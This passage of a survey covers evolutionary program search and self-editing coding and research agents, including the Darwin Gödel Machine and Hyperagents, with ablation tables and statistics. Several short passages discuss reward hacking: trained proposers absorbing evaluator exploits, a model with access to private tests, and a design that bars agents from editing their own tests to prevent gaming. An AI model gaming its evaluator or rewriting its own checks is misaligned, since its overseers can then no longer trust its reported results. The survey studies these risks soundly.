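| Stronger models | Used a single small model | Occasional better ideas, and variety | Matrix multiplication |

Removing any part lowered the final score, averaged over three runs. Novikov and colleagues call each part's contribution significant but show the losses only as curves, so the table does not rank the parts. The scoring function stayed the same, so the losses came from worse proposals, including worse choices of parent. The loss in the last row combines two causes, because a single small model is both weaker and less varied than the original pair.

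*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) also supports the first row. It used one model to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, and allowed each method 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving as it used more of its proposals, while repeated prompting improved little after the first few.

### Rejecting repeats

A model with fixed weights can easily propose the same change twice. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, a median of about 30 percent of added lines of code were identical to lines that the same lineage had already deleted. This share rose during 118 of 121 runs. In one run, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The search restored the original line within five rounds, and later deleted and restored it again.

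ShinkaEvolve tries to catch repeats before testing them. A separate model converts each new program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. If the new program's similarity to any stored program in its group exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. If it isn't, the system asks for another proposal. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues report a substantial gain over accepting every proposal, with nearly all of it coming from the numerical comparison rather than the language-model judge. They plot these results but don't give exact numbers.

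Filtering out duplicate proposals can improve variety more than accuracy. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) describes a language model that designs neural networks and then trains on its own successful designs. When the researchers turned off the duplicate filter, accuracy remained acceptable, but near-copies accumulated in the training data and each cycle added fewer distinct designs.

Asking for several candidates in a single answer may also reduce repetition, since the model can use the earlier candidates as context when writing each new one. In *TurboEvolve* (2026), only 1.91 percent of 2,299 pairs of candidates written this way were near-duplicates, and none were exact copies. However, two programs can look different and still use the same idea, and *TurboEvolve* did not compare these candidates with ones from separate requests.

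Comparing whole programs does not stop individual lines from reappearing. Pelleriti and colleagues found that lines reappeared in all four systems they studied, including ShinkaEvolve.

### Training the proposer during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the proposing model's weights, θ, fixed. *MELD* (2026) contrasts them with newer systems that train the proposing model on the problem during the search.

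Suppose one in 10,000 of a language model's proposals is an improvement. A filter can find and keep it, but the next 10,000 proposals from the same prompt will contain only about one more. Adding the improvement to the archive changes later prompts, which may help. Training the model on it changes the weights, which makes similar proposals more likely even when the prompt does not mention it.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe TTT-Discover, a system they built around an open model with 120 billion parameters. In each round, the system draws eight parents, generates 64 candidates from each (512 in total), scores them and updates the model's weights once. Fifty rounds produce 25,600 candidates and cost about $500.

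Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search for a record needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = E[ log E[ e^(βR) ] ]

where R is a candidate's reward, the inner average runs over candidates from one parent and the outer average over parents. A larger β puts more emphasis on the best candidates. In the update, each candidate counts in proportion to

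e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1

before a small correction that keeps the model close to its original version. Take three candidates with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and set β to 2. Their values are about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training makes the middle candidate less likely. A rule based on the average reward would give −1, 0 and +1 and leave the middle one alone.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on a competition to write fast code for a matrix operation used to predict protein structures. The figures are the running times, in microseconds, of the best program found in each test. Each test used the same number of candidates.

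| | Always starts from scratch | Builds on stored programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch, but cut the time by 42 percent when the model could build on stored programs. Each figure comes from one run, and the size of the effect varies between problems. On a cell biology task, a search with fixed model weights scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets, while TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, where lower is better, 25,600 independent samples from the untrained model reached 0.380906, which beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. Training improved the result to 0.380876.

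*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran the same loop on much smaller models, with and without training. On circle packing, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 2.35 with training after about 102,000 programs, compared with 2.10 without training after three times as many. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two averages differed only in the fifth decimal place because both were close to the best known answer.

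Part of such a gain might come from learning to write edits in the correct format. To check, Wang and colleagues rewarded the small model for format alone on a problem where lower scores are better. It averaged 1.678, no better than the 1.677 it reached without training, while training on the real score gave 1.641. Training on circle packing also taught the model something about improving programs in general. When they froze the trained model's weights and used it on problems it had not trained on, its average results were clearly better than the original model's, and often as good as those from training on the new problem directly.

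ThetaEvolve also penalizes duplicates during training. It gives a reward of −0.3 to a candidate identical to its parent, and it penalizes a candidate that matches any other stored program once comments are ignored. The model learns to propose fewer copies, so there are fewer for a filter to remove.

Updating a large model takes a lot of compute, so later systems train only part of the proposer. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest high-level changes, and a larger model writes the complete solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to propose changes to the tools and working procedures that the problem-solver uses, and rewards it when the best solution improves.

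All these methods make high-scoring proposals more likely, including those that score well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Wang and colleagues say that the user must design an "unhackable" evaluator. When the model's weights are fixed, a program that exploits a flaw can influence later proposals only through prompts, and deleting it from the archive removes that influence. Once the model has trained on such a program, the tendency to exploit the flaw is in its weights, and deleting the program does not remove it. Skill at improving programs carried over to new problems, so a tendency to exploit evaluators might too.

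### When AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on the training of the Gemini models that write its proposals. Training a model involves large matrix multiplications, which the software divides into tiles small enough for the chip's memory. The best tile sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing them. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, used AlphaEvolve to improve the rules on half of them, and tested the results on the other half.

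The new rules made this multiplication code 23 percent faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The work took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed. Google put the rules into use, and Novikov and colleagues describe this as a new case of Gemini optimising its own training. Proposals could change only the choice of tiles, not the mathematical operation.

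The improvement fed back to the proposer, but the effect was small. A 1 percent saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day, and halving the time would take 69 successive savings of that size. The new tiles also perform the same multiplication as the old ones, so on their own they shorten the next Gemini's training without changing what it is likely to propose.

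## Coding agents that edit themselves

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster but did not change the code that turns Gemini's answers into proposals. Some agents do edit the program they run on, including the part that makes the next edit. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, was an early experiment. Ren and colleagues describe two others: Gödel Agent, which patches its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-agent, which makes new tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the easiest to study, because Zhang and colleagues published its logs. Rong He used these logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) to work out what individual edits did.

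### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with a single agent, and each iteration begins by drawing a parent from it. An agent's probability of selection is proportional to

w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of benchmark tasks it solved, c is the number of working children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). ShinkaEvolve's rule has the same form, with the median score in place of 0.5.

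Suppose the archive holds three agents. The original solves 20 percent of its tasks and has five working children, so its weight is 0.047/6, or about 0.008. The second solves 40 percent and has one child, so its weight is 0.269/2, or about 0.134. The third solves 50 percent but has four children, so its weight is 0.5/5, or 0.1. The program would pick them as parents about 3, 55 and 41 percent of the time, so it would pick the second agent more often than the best one.

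The program then chooses what the edit should address. On the Polyglot benchmark, it always picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. On SWE-bench, it first considers three goals that the designers wrote. It goes through them in order, choosing each applicable goal with a 25 percent chance and stopping once it chooses one. The first goal is to fix the parent's failure to return code, and it applies only if the parent returned none on at least 10 percent of its tasks. The second is to deal with randomness in the agent's results, and it always applies. The third is to cope with overlong inputs, and it applies only if the parent ran into that limit on a failed task. If the program chooses none of these goals, it picks a failed task at random. For a parent that qualifies for all three goals, this happens 0.75³, or 42 percent, of the time.

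For a failed task, the program sends o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, a prompt containing the parent's source code, the log of its attempt, the code it submitted, and the private tests with their results. The program instructs o1 to write one detailed plan for improving the agent's coding ability that isn't specific to any one bug report or project. The prompt also includes advice, for instance that new tools should work in any project and that the agent doesn't need to be forced to use them.

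The reasoning model summarises what went wrong, lists possible improvements, picks one and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent agent receives only this request and a suggestion for carrying it out. It then edits a copy of its own code without seeing the failure.

The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. Promising agents go on to 50 more tasks, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents attempt 200. Admission to the archive is therefore a weak filter, and most of the selection happens when the program draws the next parent.

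### Scores and ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language models' weights stayed the same, so these gains came from the scaffold. The best agents could edit part of a file, make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose among them.

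Because o1 could read the private tests, it could have proposed writing the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The evolved SWE-bench agent also outperformed the original with a model it had not used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of the tasks and the original solved 19.0 percent. The evolved Polyglot agent had a smaller advantage when its model was changed. It had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it solved 33.3 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for the original.

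Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the method to see which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

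Without an archive of earlier agents, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot. One bad edit affects every later agent in that version, whereas the full system can return to an earlier agent. Two of the ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents.

In the version with a fixed editor, the original agent edits every descendant. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between this version and the full system to self-improvement, reasoning that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code. The final scores can't establish that, because they reflect both the quality of the edits and the effect of choosing among them.

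### Do edits repair the failures that prompt them?

*Directedness* is how much more often a change repairs the failure that prompted it than the parent's other failures. For a single edit, He defines it as

d = Y(e) − (average of Y over the parent's other failures)

where e is the failure shown and Y is 1 for a task the child solves and 0 for a task it doesn't. Suppose the parent failed 41 tasks, and the child solves the one that o1 read about and 4 of the other 40. Then d = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it solves the same 4 but not the target, d = −0.1. A single value means little, but over many edits the average should be close to zero if the choice of failure makes no difference.

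The comparison is fair because the Darwin Gödel Machine picks the failed task at random, so the task is, on average, no easier or harder than the parent's other failures.

The logs cover the full system, the fixed editor and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks. They contain 145 edits that started from a failed task (the target) and produced a working child that was tested on that task. Of these edits, 12 repaired the target, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3 percent for targets and 11.6 percent for the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the full system's run on SWE-bench, none of the 23 edits repaired its target.

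Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here because earlier edits affect which parents and failures come up later. He therefore used a test that works like a series of fair bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each edit by

1 + λ(y − q)

where y is 1 if the child repaired its target and 0 if not, q is the probability of that by chance, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a repair multiplies the stake by 1.45 and a miss multiplies it by 0.95. If the failure shown makes no difference, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Averaged over 20 values of λ, it ended at 0.15.

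He also checked whether edits favoured tasks in the same programming language or software project as the target, and found no detectable effect either.

Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 made the same proposal after three different failures from two projects, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. The proposal is sensible, and the prompt had asked for a general improvement, but the repetition suggests that o1's proposals depended more on its own tendencies and the standing instructions than on the log it was given. If so, feeding an unsafe action back into a similar loop would not make the loop much more likely to fix that particular action.

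In the three SWE-bench runs, edits with a goal written by the designer raised scores by an average of 0.34 points, about the same as the 0.33 points for edits based on a diagnosed failure. The goals may have had their intended effect in agents that survived, since every well-tested child with the goal of fixing empty answers returned fewer of them than its parent. But an edit could break the agent, and across all attempts the evidence that the goals helped is weak.

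A real effect may still have gone undetected, since the confidence interval allows an advantage of 2 points, or about a sixth more repairs than the 11.6 percent base rate. Low directedness is also compatible with some useful diagnosis. He illustrates this with a model in which each failure has one cause and each edit removes one cause. Suppose two equally common scaffold faults together cause 17 percent of the failures, and no edit can fix the rest. An editor that always identified the right fault would repair its target 17 percent of the time and any other given failure 8.5 percent of the time, a directedness of 8.5 points. Directedness would be below 2 points only if the editor found and fixed the right fault in less than about a quarter of the failures caused by either fault. The 17 percent figure comes from the full system's SWE-bench run, where that share of failures had a visible scaffold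 problem, but nobody knows how many of the others an edit could have fixed. And if one fault caused every failure, directedness would be zero even for an edit that repaired them all.

The system also used older models, o1 for the diagnosis and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the edits, both from 2024. Today's models may well be much better at tracing a failure to its cause. The logs cover a single system, and no comparable analysis exists for a current one.

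### A rising score from edits that average nothing

Whether or not the edits were aimed at the failures, they did little to improve scores on average. In the full system's SWE-bench run, a child scored an average of 1.1 points above its parent on the tasks both had attempted. With only 39 parent-child pairs and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, that gain is about one standard error from zero. A typical edit fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6.

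He then asked whether selection alone could turn such edits into a rise from 20 to 50 percent. In a simplified case, suppose each edit raises or lowers the score by 6 points with equal probability, and the system always builds on the best version so far. Five successful edits raise the score from 20 to 50, and getting them takes about ten attempts, even though the average effect of an edit is zero.

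He's simulation was more realistic. Each simulated edit had a true effect drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero and a spread estimated from the logs (6.4 points for the full system). The simulation also used the measured share of working agents, added random error to every score and followed the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents. He ran it 2,000 times for each version.

| Version | Highest score observed | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
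|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

All three observed results fall within the simulated ranges, but this does not prove that selection produced the rise. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, and the ranges are wide enough to include quite different outcomes. The ranges for the full system and the fixed editor also overlap so much that a single run of each provides little information about the 11-point gap between them.

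The version without an archive gives a more direct upper limit on the quality of the edits, because each working child replaced its parent regardless of score. Its score started at 20 percent and never rose above 23.3 percent. Under He's assumptions about noise, the average gain per edit is unlikely to have been more than about half a point.

The proposer matters even if the average effect of its edits is zero. The simulation needs some edits that truly add 5 or 10 points, and random changes to Python code would almost never do that. Claude and o1 produced working agents about half the time, and enough large improvements for selection to find. Two language models with the same average effect could still give very different results if one produced more large gains, or more changes of a kind that the benchmark doesn't measure.

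### Self-editing and viability

In the logs, self-editing clearly produced working agents more often than the fixed editor did. On SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts produced a working agent when the parent edited itself, compared with 33 percent when the original agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 percent.

The gap between self-editing and the fixed editor grew over time. In the SWE-bench runs, viability under self-editing rose from 43 percent in the first half to 55 percent in the second, while viability with the fixed editor fell from 42 to 23 percent. Both editors used the same language model, so the difference came from the scaffold around it. As the descendants' code changed, the original agent's edits broke it more often.

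This supports part of Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because self-editing did improve the supply of candidates. But He found no sign that better agents made better edits. In the full system's run, the estimated effect of a parent's quality on its child's improvement was slightly negative and statistically uncertain. Self-editing seems to have produced more working agents to choose from, without increasing how much each one improved on its parent. That benefit is limited, because viability starting from 43 percent can grow by a factor of at most 2.3.

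### When the editor sees the failure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that makes the edit gets its information about a failure from a general write-up. Other experiments removed this step. Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of written instructions. It then read one question it had got wrong, along with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

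These edits were directed at the question shown. Of 27 revised versions, 14 (52 percent) corrected the answer to that question, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The repair rate for other failures was 27 percent.

The revisions also lowered the agent's average score by 19.0 points, and only 4 of the 27 versions beat the original. Out of 180 answers, a typical revision fixed about 10 and broke about 44, a net loss of about 19 percent. More than half of the broken answers ran past the length limit, used the wrong format or had no answer line, often because the model had rewritten the instruction that controlled length and format. More lenient scoring cut the loss by about half, to 9.8 points.

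He then added faulty rules to the original instructions so that many failures had a common cause. One rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Another was to write counts as words, so the agent answered "five" where the scoring program expected "5". Edits to these instructions were also directed, and this time they raised the score by an average of 5.4 points.

The model fixed the rounding rule more reliably than the counting rule. In five of the six revisions prompted by a rounding failure, it narrowed the rounding rule and repaired the target. It received 12 failures caused by the counting rule, along with the right answers, but never fixed that rule. In six of these cases, it wrongly diagnosed the agent as having failed to write the number as a word. Two revisions restated the faulty rule more firmly.

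A second study followed a plan written in advance and scored the results on questions the editor had never seen. It compared revisions the editor made after seeing the target failure with those it made after seeing a similar failure from the same category. Seeing the target failure raised its repair rate by 20.0 points for Qwen3-4B. For Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of about the same size, the increase was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

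In this study, He kept the instructions on length and answer format out of the editable text. The average loss on the original instructions then shrank to between 0.2 and 1.0 points for Qwen3-4B. Other details also differed between the studies, but the loss probably shrank because the smaller search space kept the model from proposing its most damaging edits.

Limiting what a model could edit did not always prevent harmful changes. Phi-4-mini broke more correct answers when it could edit only one part of the instructions than when it could rewrite them all. Filtering the proposals also did not create improvements that they lacked. In one experiment, each loop made eight edits and kept a new version only if its score on a separate set of questions did not drop. The final versions gained 14.5 points on unseen questions when the starting instructions contained a planted rounding error, but only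 0.4 points when the loop started from the original instructions.

The last test used an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs, with bugs planted in its library of helper functions. Directedness disappeared in this test because a similar failure came from the same bug as the target and was just as useful to the editor. The edits still worked, and accuracy on unseen questions rose by 11.2 points when He told the model which function to edit. An editor can therefore make good use of a failure without favouring it, and we can't rule out from the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs that the system sometimes did this.

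He's experiments differ from the Darwin Gödel Machine in the model, the tasks and what the editor could change, as well as in the information it was given. They show that a language model can direct an edit at a failure, but they don't explain why the edits in the logs weren't directed at failures. Models of the size He used are also much weaker than those that run current coding agents.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

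The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a good coding agent will also have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their system instead judges an agent by its whole line of descent. It pools the test results of the agent and all its descendants:

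estimated promise = tasks passed / (tasks passed + tasks failed)

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children solve 2 of 10 each. Together, the three succeed in 10 of 30 attempts, or 33 percent. Agent B solves 4 of 10, but its two children solve 6 and 7, for a total of 17 in 30, or 57 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants.

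To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near that agent's estimate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for lines with few results, so these lines can still be chosen. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. The system decides separately when to make a new agent and when to run another test on an existing one, so it doesn't have to run a full set of tests on an agent that has failed its first nine tasks.

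Pooled results predicted the descendants' best scores better than individual scores did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the test results most closely tied to the outcome they were predicting.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine in computing time than in final performance. All methods started from the same agent and were allowed 800 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine went from 40.0 to 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, they reached 30.5 and 27.1 percent, respectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much computing time on SWE-bench, partly because it runs more of its work in parallel.

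A longer search with GPT-5 mini used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On unseen tasks from another version of the benchmark, the resulting agent solved 40.1 percent and the original solved 34.8 percent, so the improvement carried over but was about a third smaller.

Wang, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues prove that a system with exact knowledge of each line's future promise could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. Their actual system only estimates that promise. The estimate changes which agent the next edit starts from, but not how the system produces the edit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that both systems base each edit on a single attempt at a single task.

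### Making the proposing routine editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its tools and working methods, but it cannot change the human-written prompt used to request improvements from o1. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project also led by Jenny Zhang, removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can edit itself as well as the task agent, so it can change how it produces later edits.

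Its first prompt is a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. There is no separate diagnosis and no advice about what makes a good tool.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tools and working methods | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Routine that decides what to change | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
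| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

On coding tasks, the extra freedom did not lead to higher scores. Over five runs, the hyperagent's median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, compared with 14.2 to 30.7 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the hyperagent had no routine designed for coding and had to develop one.

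The benefit was clearer on other kinds of work. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper, and in another, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians on held-out tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
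| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, made for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The hyperagent clearly beat the version whose meta agent could not change. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so it roughly matched what people achieved by rewriting the prompt for each task. The rise from zero on paper review overstates the improvement, because the initial agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format and part of the gain came from learning the right one.

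Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving agents in general. They moved hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent.

| What they transferred | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
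| Only the task agent | 0.100 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the most direct evidence from any of these systems that a proposer can improve while its language model stays the same. But the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so the test partly measured how quickly a meta agent fixed that problem. The advantage also shrank over more iterations. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and a fresh one reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

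The code shows some of what the meta agents added. One wrote a program to record scores across generations and calculate whether they were rising. Another addition was a memory file of notes. According to one note, the latest version accepted 94 percent of papers because the version before it had overcorrected. The next note described a new prompt with stricter criteria for rejection. The meta agent consulted these notes when it made later edits, so its proposals could account for what had already failed.

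These logs can't be used directly with He's measure of directedness because the measure depends on showing the editor a randomly chosen failure, whereas a hyperagent's meta agent chooses which results to read.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let the hyperagent modify the tests, the task data, the language model or the number of iterations, partly to prevent it from gaming its evaluation. In a preliminary experiment, they did let it modify the rule for choosing parents. They suggest that future versions could also edit their evaluation procedures, and eventually their own hardware.

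## Research agents and the source of their ideas

Machine-learning research tasks often give an agent only a score to raise, unlike bug reports, which describe what a program should do. The agent therefore has to decide what to try as well as write the code. It might train a larger network, clean the data or switch to a different kind of model, and each attempt can take hours to test.

### How AIDE produces its next experiment

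*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that many research agents follow. AIDE treats research as a search over Python scripts and stores each script and its score in a tree. It has three operators. *Draft* writes a new script from scratch, *debug* repairs a script that crashed, and *improve* makes exactly one change to a working script, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in score comes from that change. Each prompt includes a summary of earlier attempts and a short description of the data.

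A fixed rule picks the operator. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) sets it out for runs of 30 scripts:

1. If there are fewer than five drafts, write another.
2. Otherwise, choose at random between debugging and improving.
3. To debug, pick a random broken script that has not already been through too many repairs. If there is none, improve instead.
4. To improve, take the best working script. If every script is broken, write a new draft.

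In one logged run from *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), an agent with the same three operators, running OpenAI's o3, had to label online comments as toxic, threatening, insulting and so on. The model planned to fine-tune DeBERTa, an existing language model, with two training techniques that its earlier attempts had not used. The script crashed after 31 seconds because it included a setting that DeBERTa doesn't accept. The debug operator received the error message and removed the setting. The repaired script ran for two hours and scored 0.9926 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The agent then began planning an improvement.

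The approach here came from the draft, and the repair involved almost no choice. If the other four drafts had scored 0.97 or less, AIDE would spend all its improvements on the DeBERTa script and its descendants. The first five drafts therefore largely determine which approaches a run explores.

The usual test for such agents is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. An agent earns a medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human entries. AIDE earned a medal in 8.7 percent of attempts with GPT-4o and 16.9 percent with o1-preview, so changing the model while keeping the same operators nearly doubled the rate. By August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei, had reached 70.2 percent.

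### Better search or better operators

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, asked which part of AIDE held it back. They separated the operators from the search policy, which is the rule for choosing the script to work on next. AIDE's policy is greedy because it always improves the best script. One alternative they tried was Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives credit to scripts it has rarely visited:

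priority = Q + c √( ln N / n )

Q is the average score of a script and its descendants, scaled from 0 to 1. N is the number of visits to its parent, n is the number of visits to the script itself, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose a parent has had 20 visits, 16 of them to script A, with a Q of 0.9, and 4 to script B, with a Q of 0.7. With c at 0.25, the priorities are 1.01 and 0.92, so the search chooses A. With c at 0.75, they are 1.22 and 1.35, so it chooses B.

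With AIDE's operators, the policy made hardly any difference. Medal rates were about the same for c at 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and an evolutionary policy did no better. Toledo and colleagues then kept the greedy policy and rewrote the operators. They prompted the model to reason at greater length and to write simple solutions first and more complex ones later. When drafting or improving, the model sees only the other attempts made from the same starting point, which encourages it to try something different. When debugging, it sees the full chain of earlier repairs, so it is less likely to undo one and then redo it.

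On the 22 easier tasks of MLE-bench, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8 to 45.5 percent. Tree search then raised it to about 47 percent. The operators therefore seemed to be the bottleneck, but the new ones also doubled the amount of text the model wrote, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

That gain of 5.7 points is smaller than two other differences found in the same experiments. Running AIDE with o1-preview in better software, without changing the agent's design, raised its medal rate from 35.2 to 45.9 percent. The agents would also have gained 9 to 13 points if they had submitted the script with the best score on the hidden test data instead of the one with the best score on their own validation data. No real agent can see the test scores, but the size of that gap suggests that poor selection hurt these agents' results more than poor operators did.

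Several of the same researchers later argued in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) that noise had distorted their finding. The earlier agents had split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug could make a poor script look excellent. Unreliable scores could also hide the advantage of a good search policy, as they had in architecture search.

Their new agent, AIRA2, never sees the labels used to score its scripts, and every script is scored on the same data split. It also replaces the single-prompt operators with interactive ones, which are small agents that can inspect the data, run trial experiments and fix errors before submitting a script. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one part of the agent at a time. The figures are the average percentage of human competitors that the agent would have beaten on 30 MLE-bench tasks.

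| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Single-prompt operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| No evolution: every script starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Full system with a newer Gemini model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Interactive operators helped most when time was short. Their advantage shrank from 5.5 points at 3 hours to 2.3 points at 72 hours, and the 72-hour gap is smaller than the standard error of either score. Single-prompt operators seem to be slower but eventually score nearly as well, because the loop passes error messages from one attempt to the next.

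Evolution helped more over time, and removing it lowered the score by 10.8 points at 72 hours. But this doesn't show that a sophisticated search policy beats a greedy one, because the agents without evolution started from scratch every time. AIRA2's own policy is also fairly greedy. It ranks the scripts and weights each by the fifth power of its rank from the bottom, so in a population of ten the best script is the parent 45 percent of the time. As in AlphaEvolve, evolution mainly supplies a good script in the prompt.

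At every time limit, the newer model improved results more than the interactive operators did. In these experiments, reliable scores and a stronger language model mattered most, and the operators' design mattered mainly for speed.

### The disagreement over diversity

If five drafts settle the approach, an agent whose drafts are all alike should do worse. Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested this on 11,000 MLE-bench runs with six language models. They recorded which kind of model each agent planned to train in its first drafts, at most five per task, and calculated the entropy of those choices:

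H = − Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of drafts that use each kind of model. Eight equally common kinds give an entropy of 3, and sixteen give 4.

Changing only the scaffold changed this measure. When both ran on o3, AIDE used decision trees or convolutional networks in 70 percent of its drafts, while the greedy agent with Toledo and colleagues' operators spread 68 percent of its drafts over four approaches. Across all the agents, entropy and medal rate had a correlation of 0.57.

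That correlation has at least two possible explanations besides a benefit from variety. Three stronger models had high diversity and high scores, while three weaker ones were low on both, so more capable models might simply produce more varied drafts as well as better results. The entropy also pools drafts from many tasks, since five drafts for one task can't have an entropy above log₂ 5, or 2.32, and the reported values run from about 2.5 to 4.5. An agent that matched its approach to each task could therefore have high entropy and good scores even if its five drafts for any one task were identical. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also counted the different approaches within each task's first five drafts, which avoids the pooling problem.

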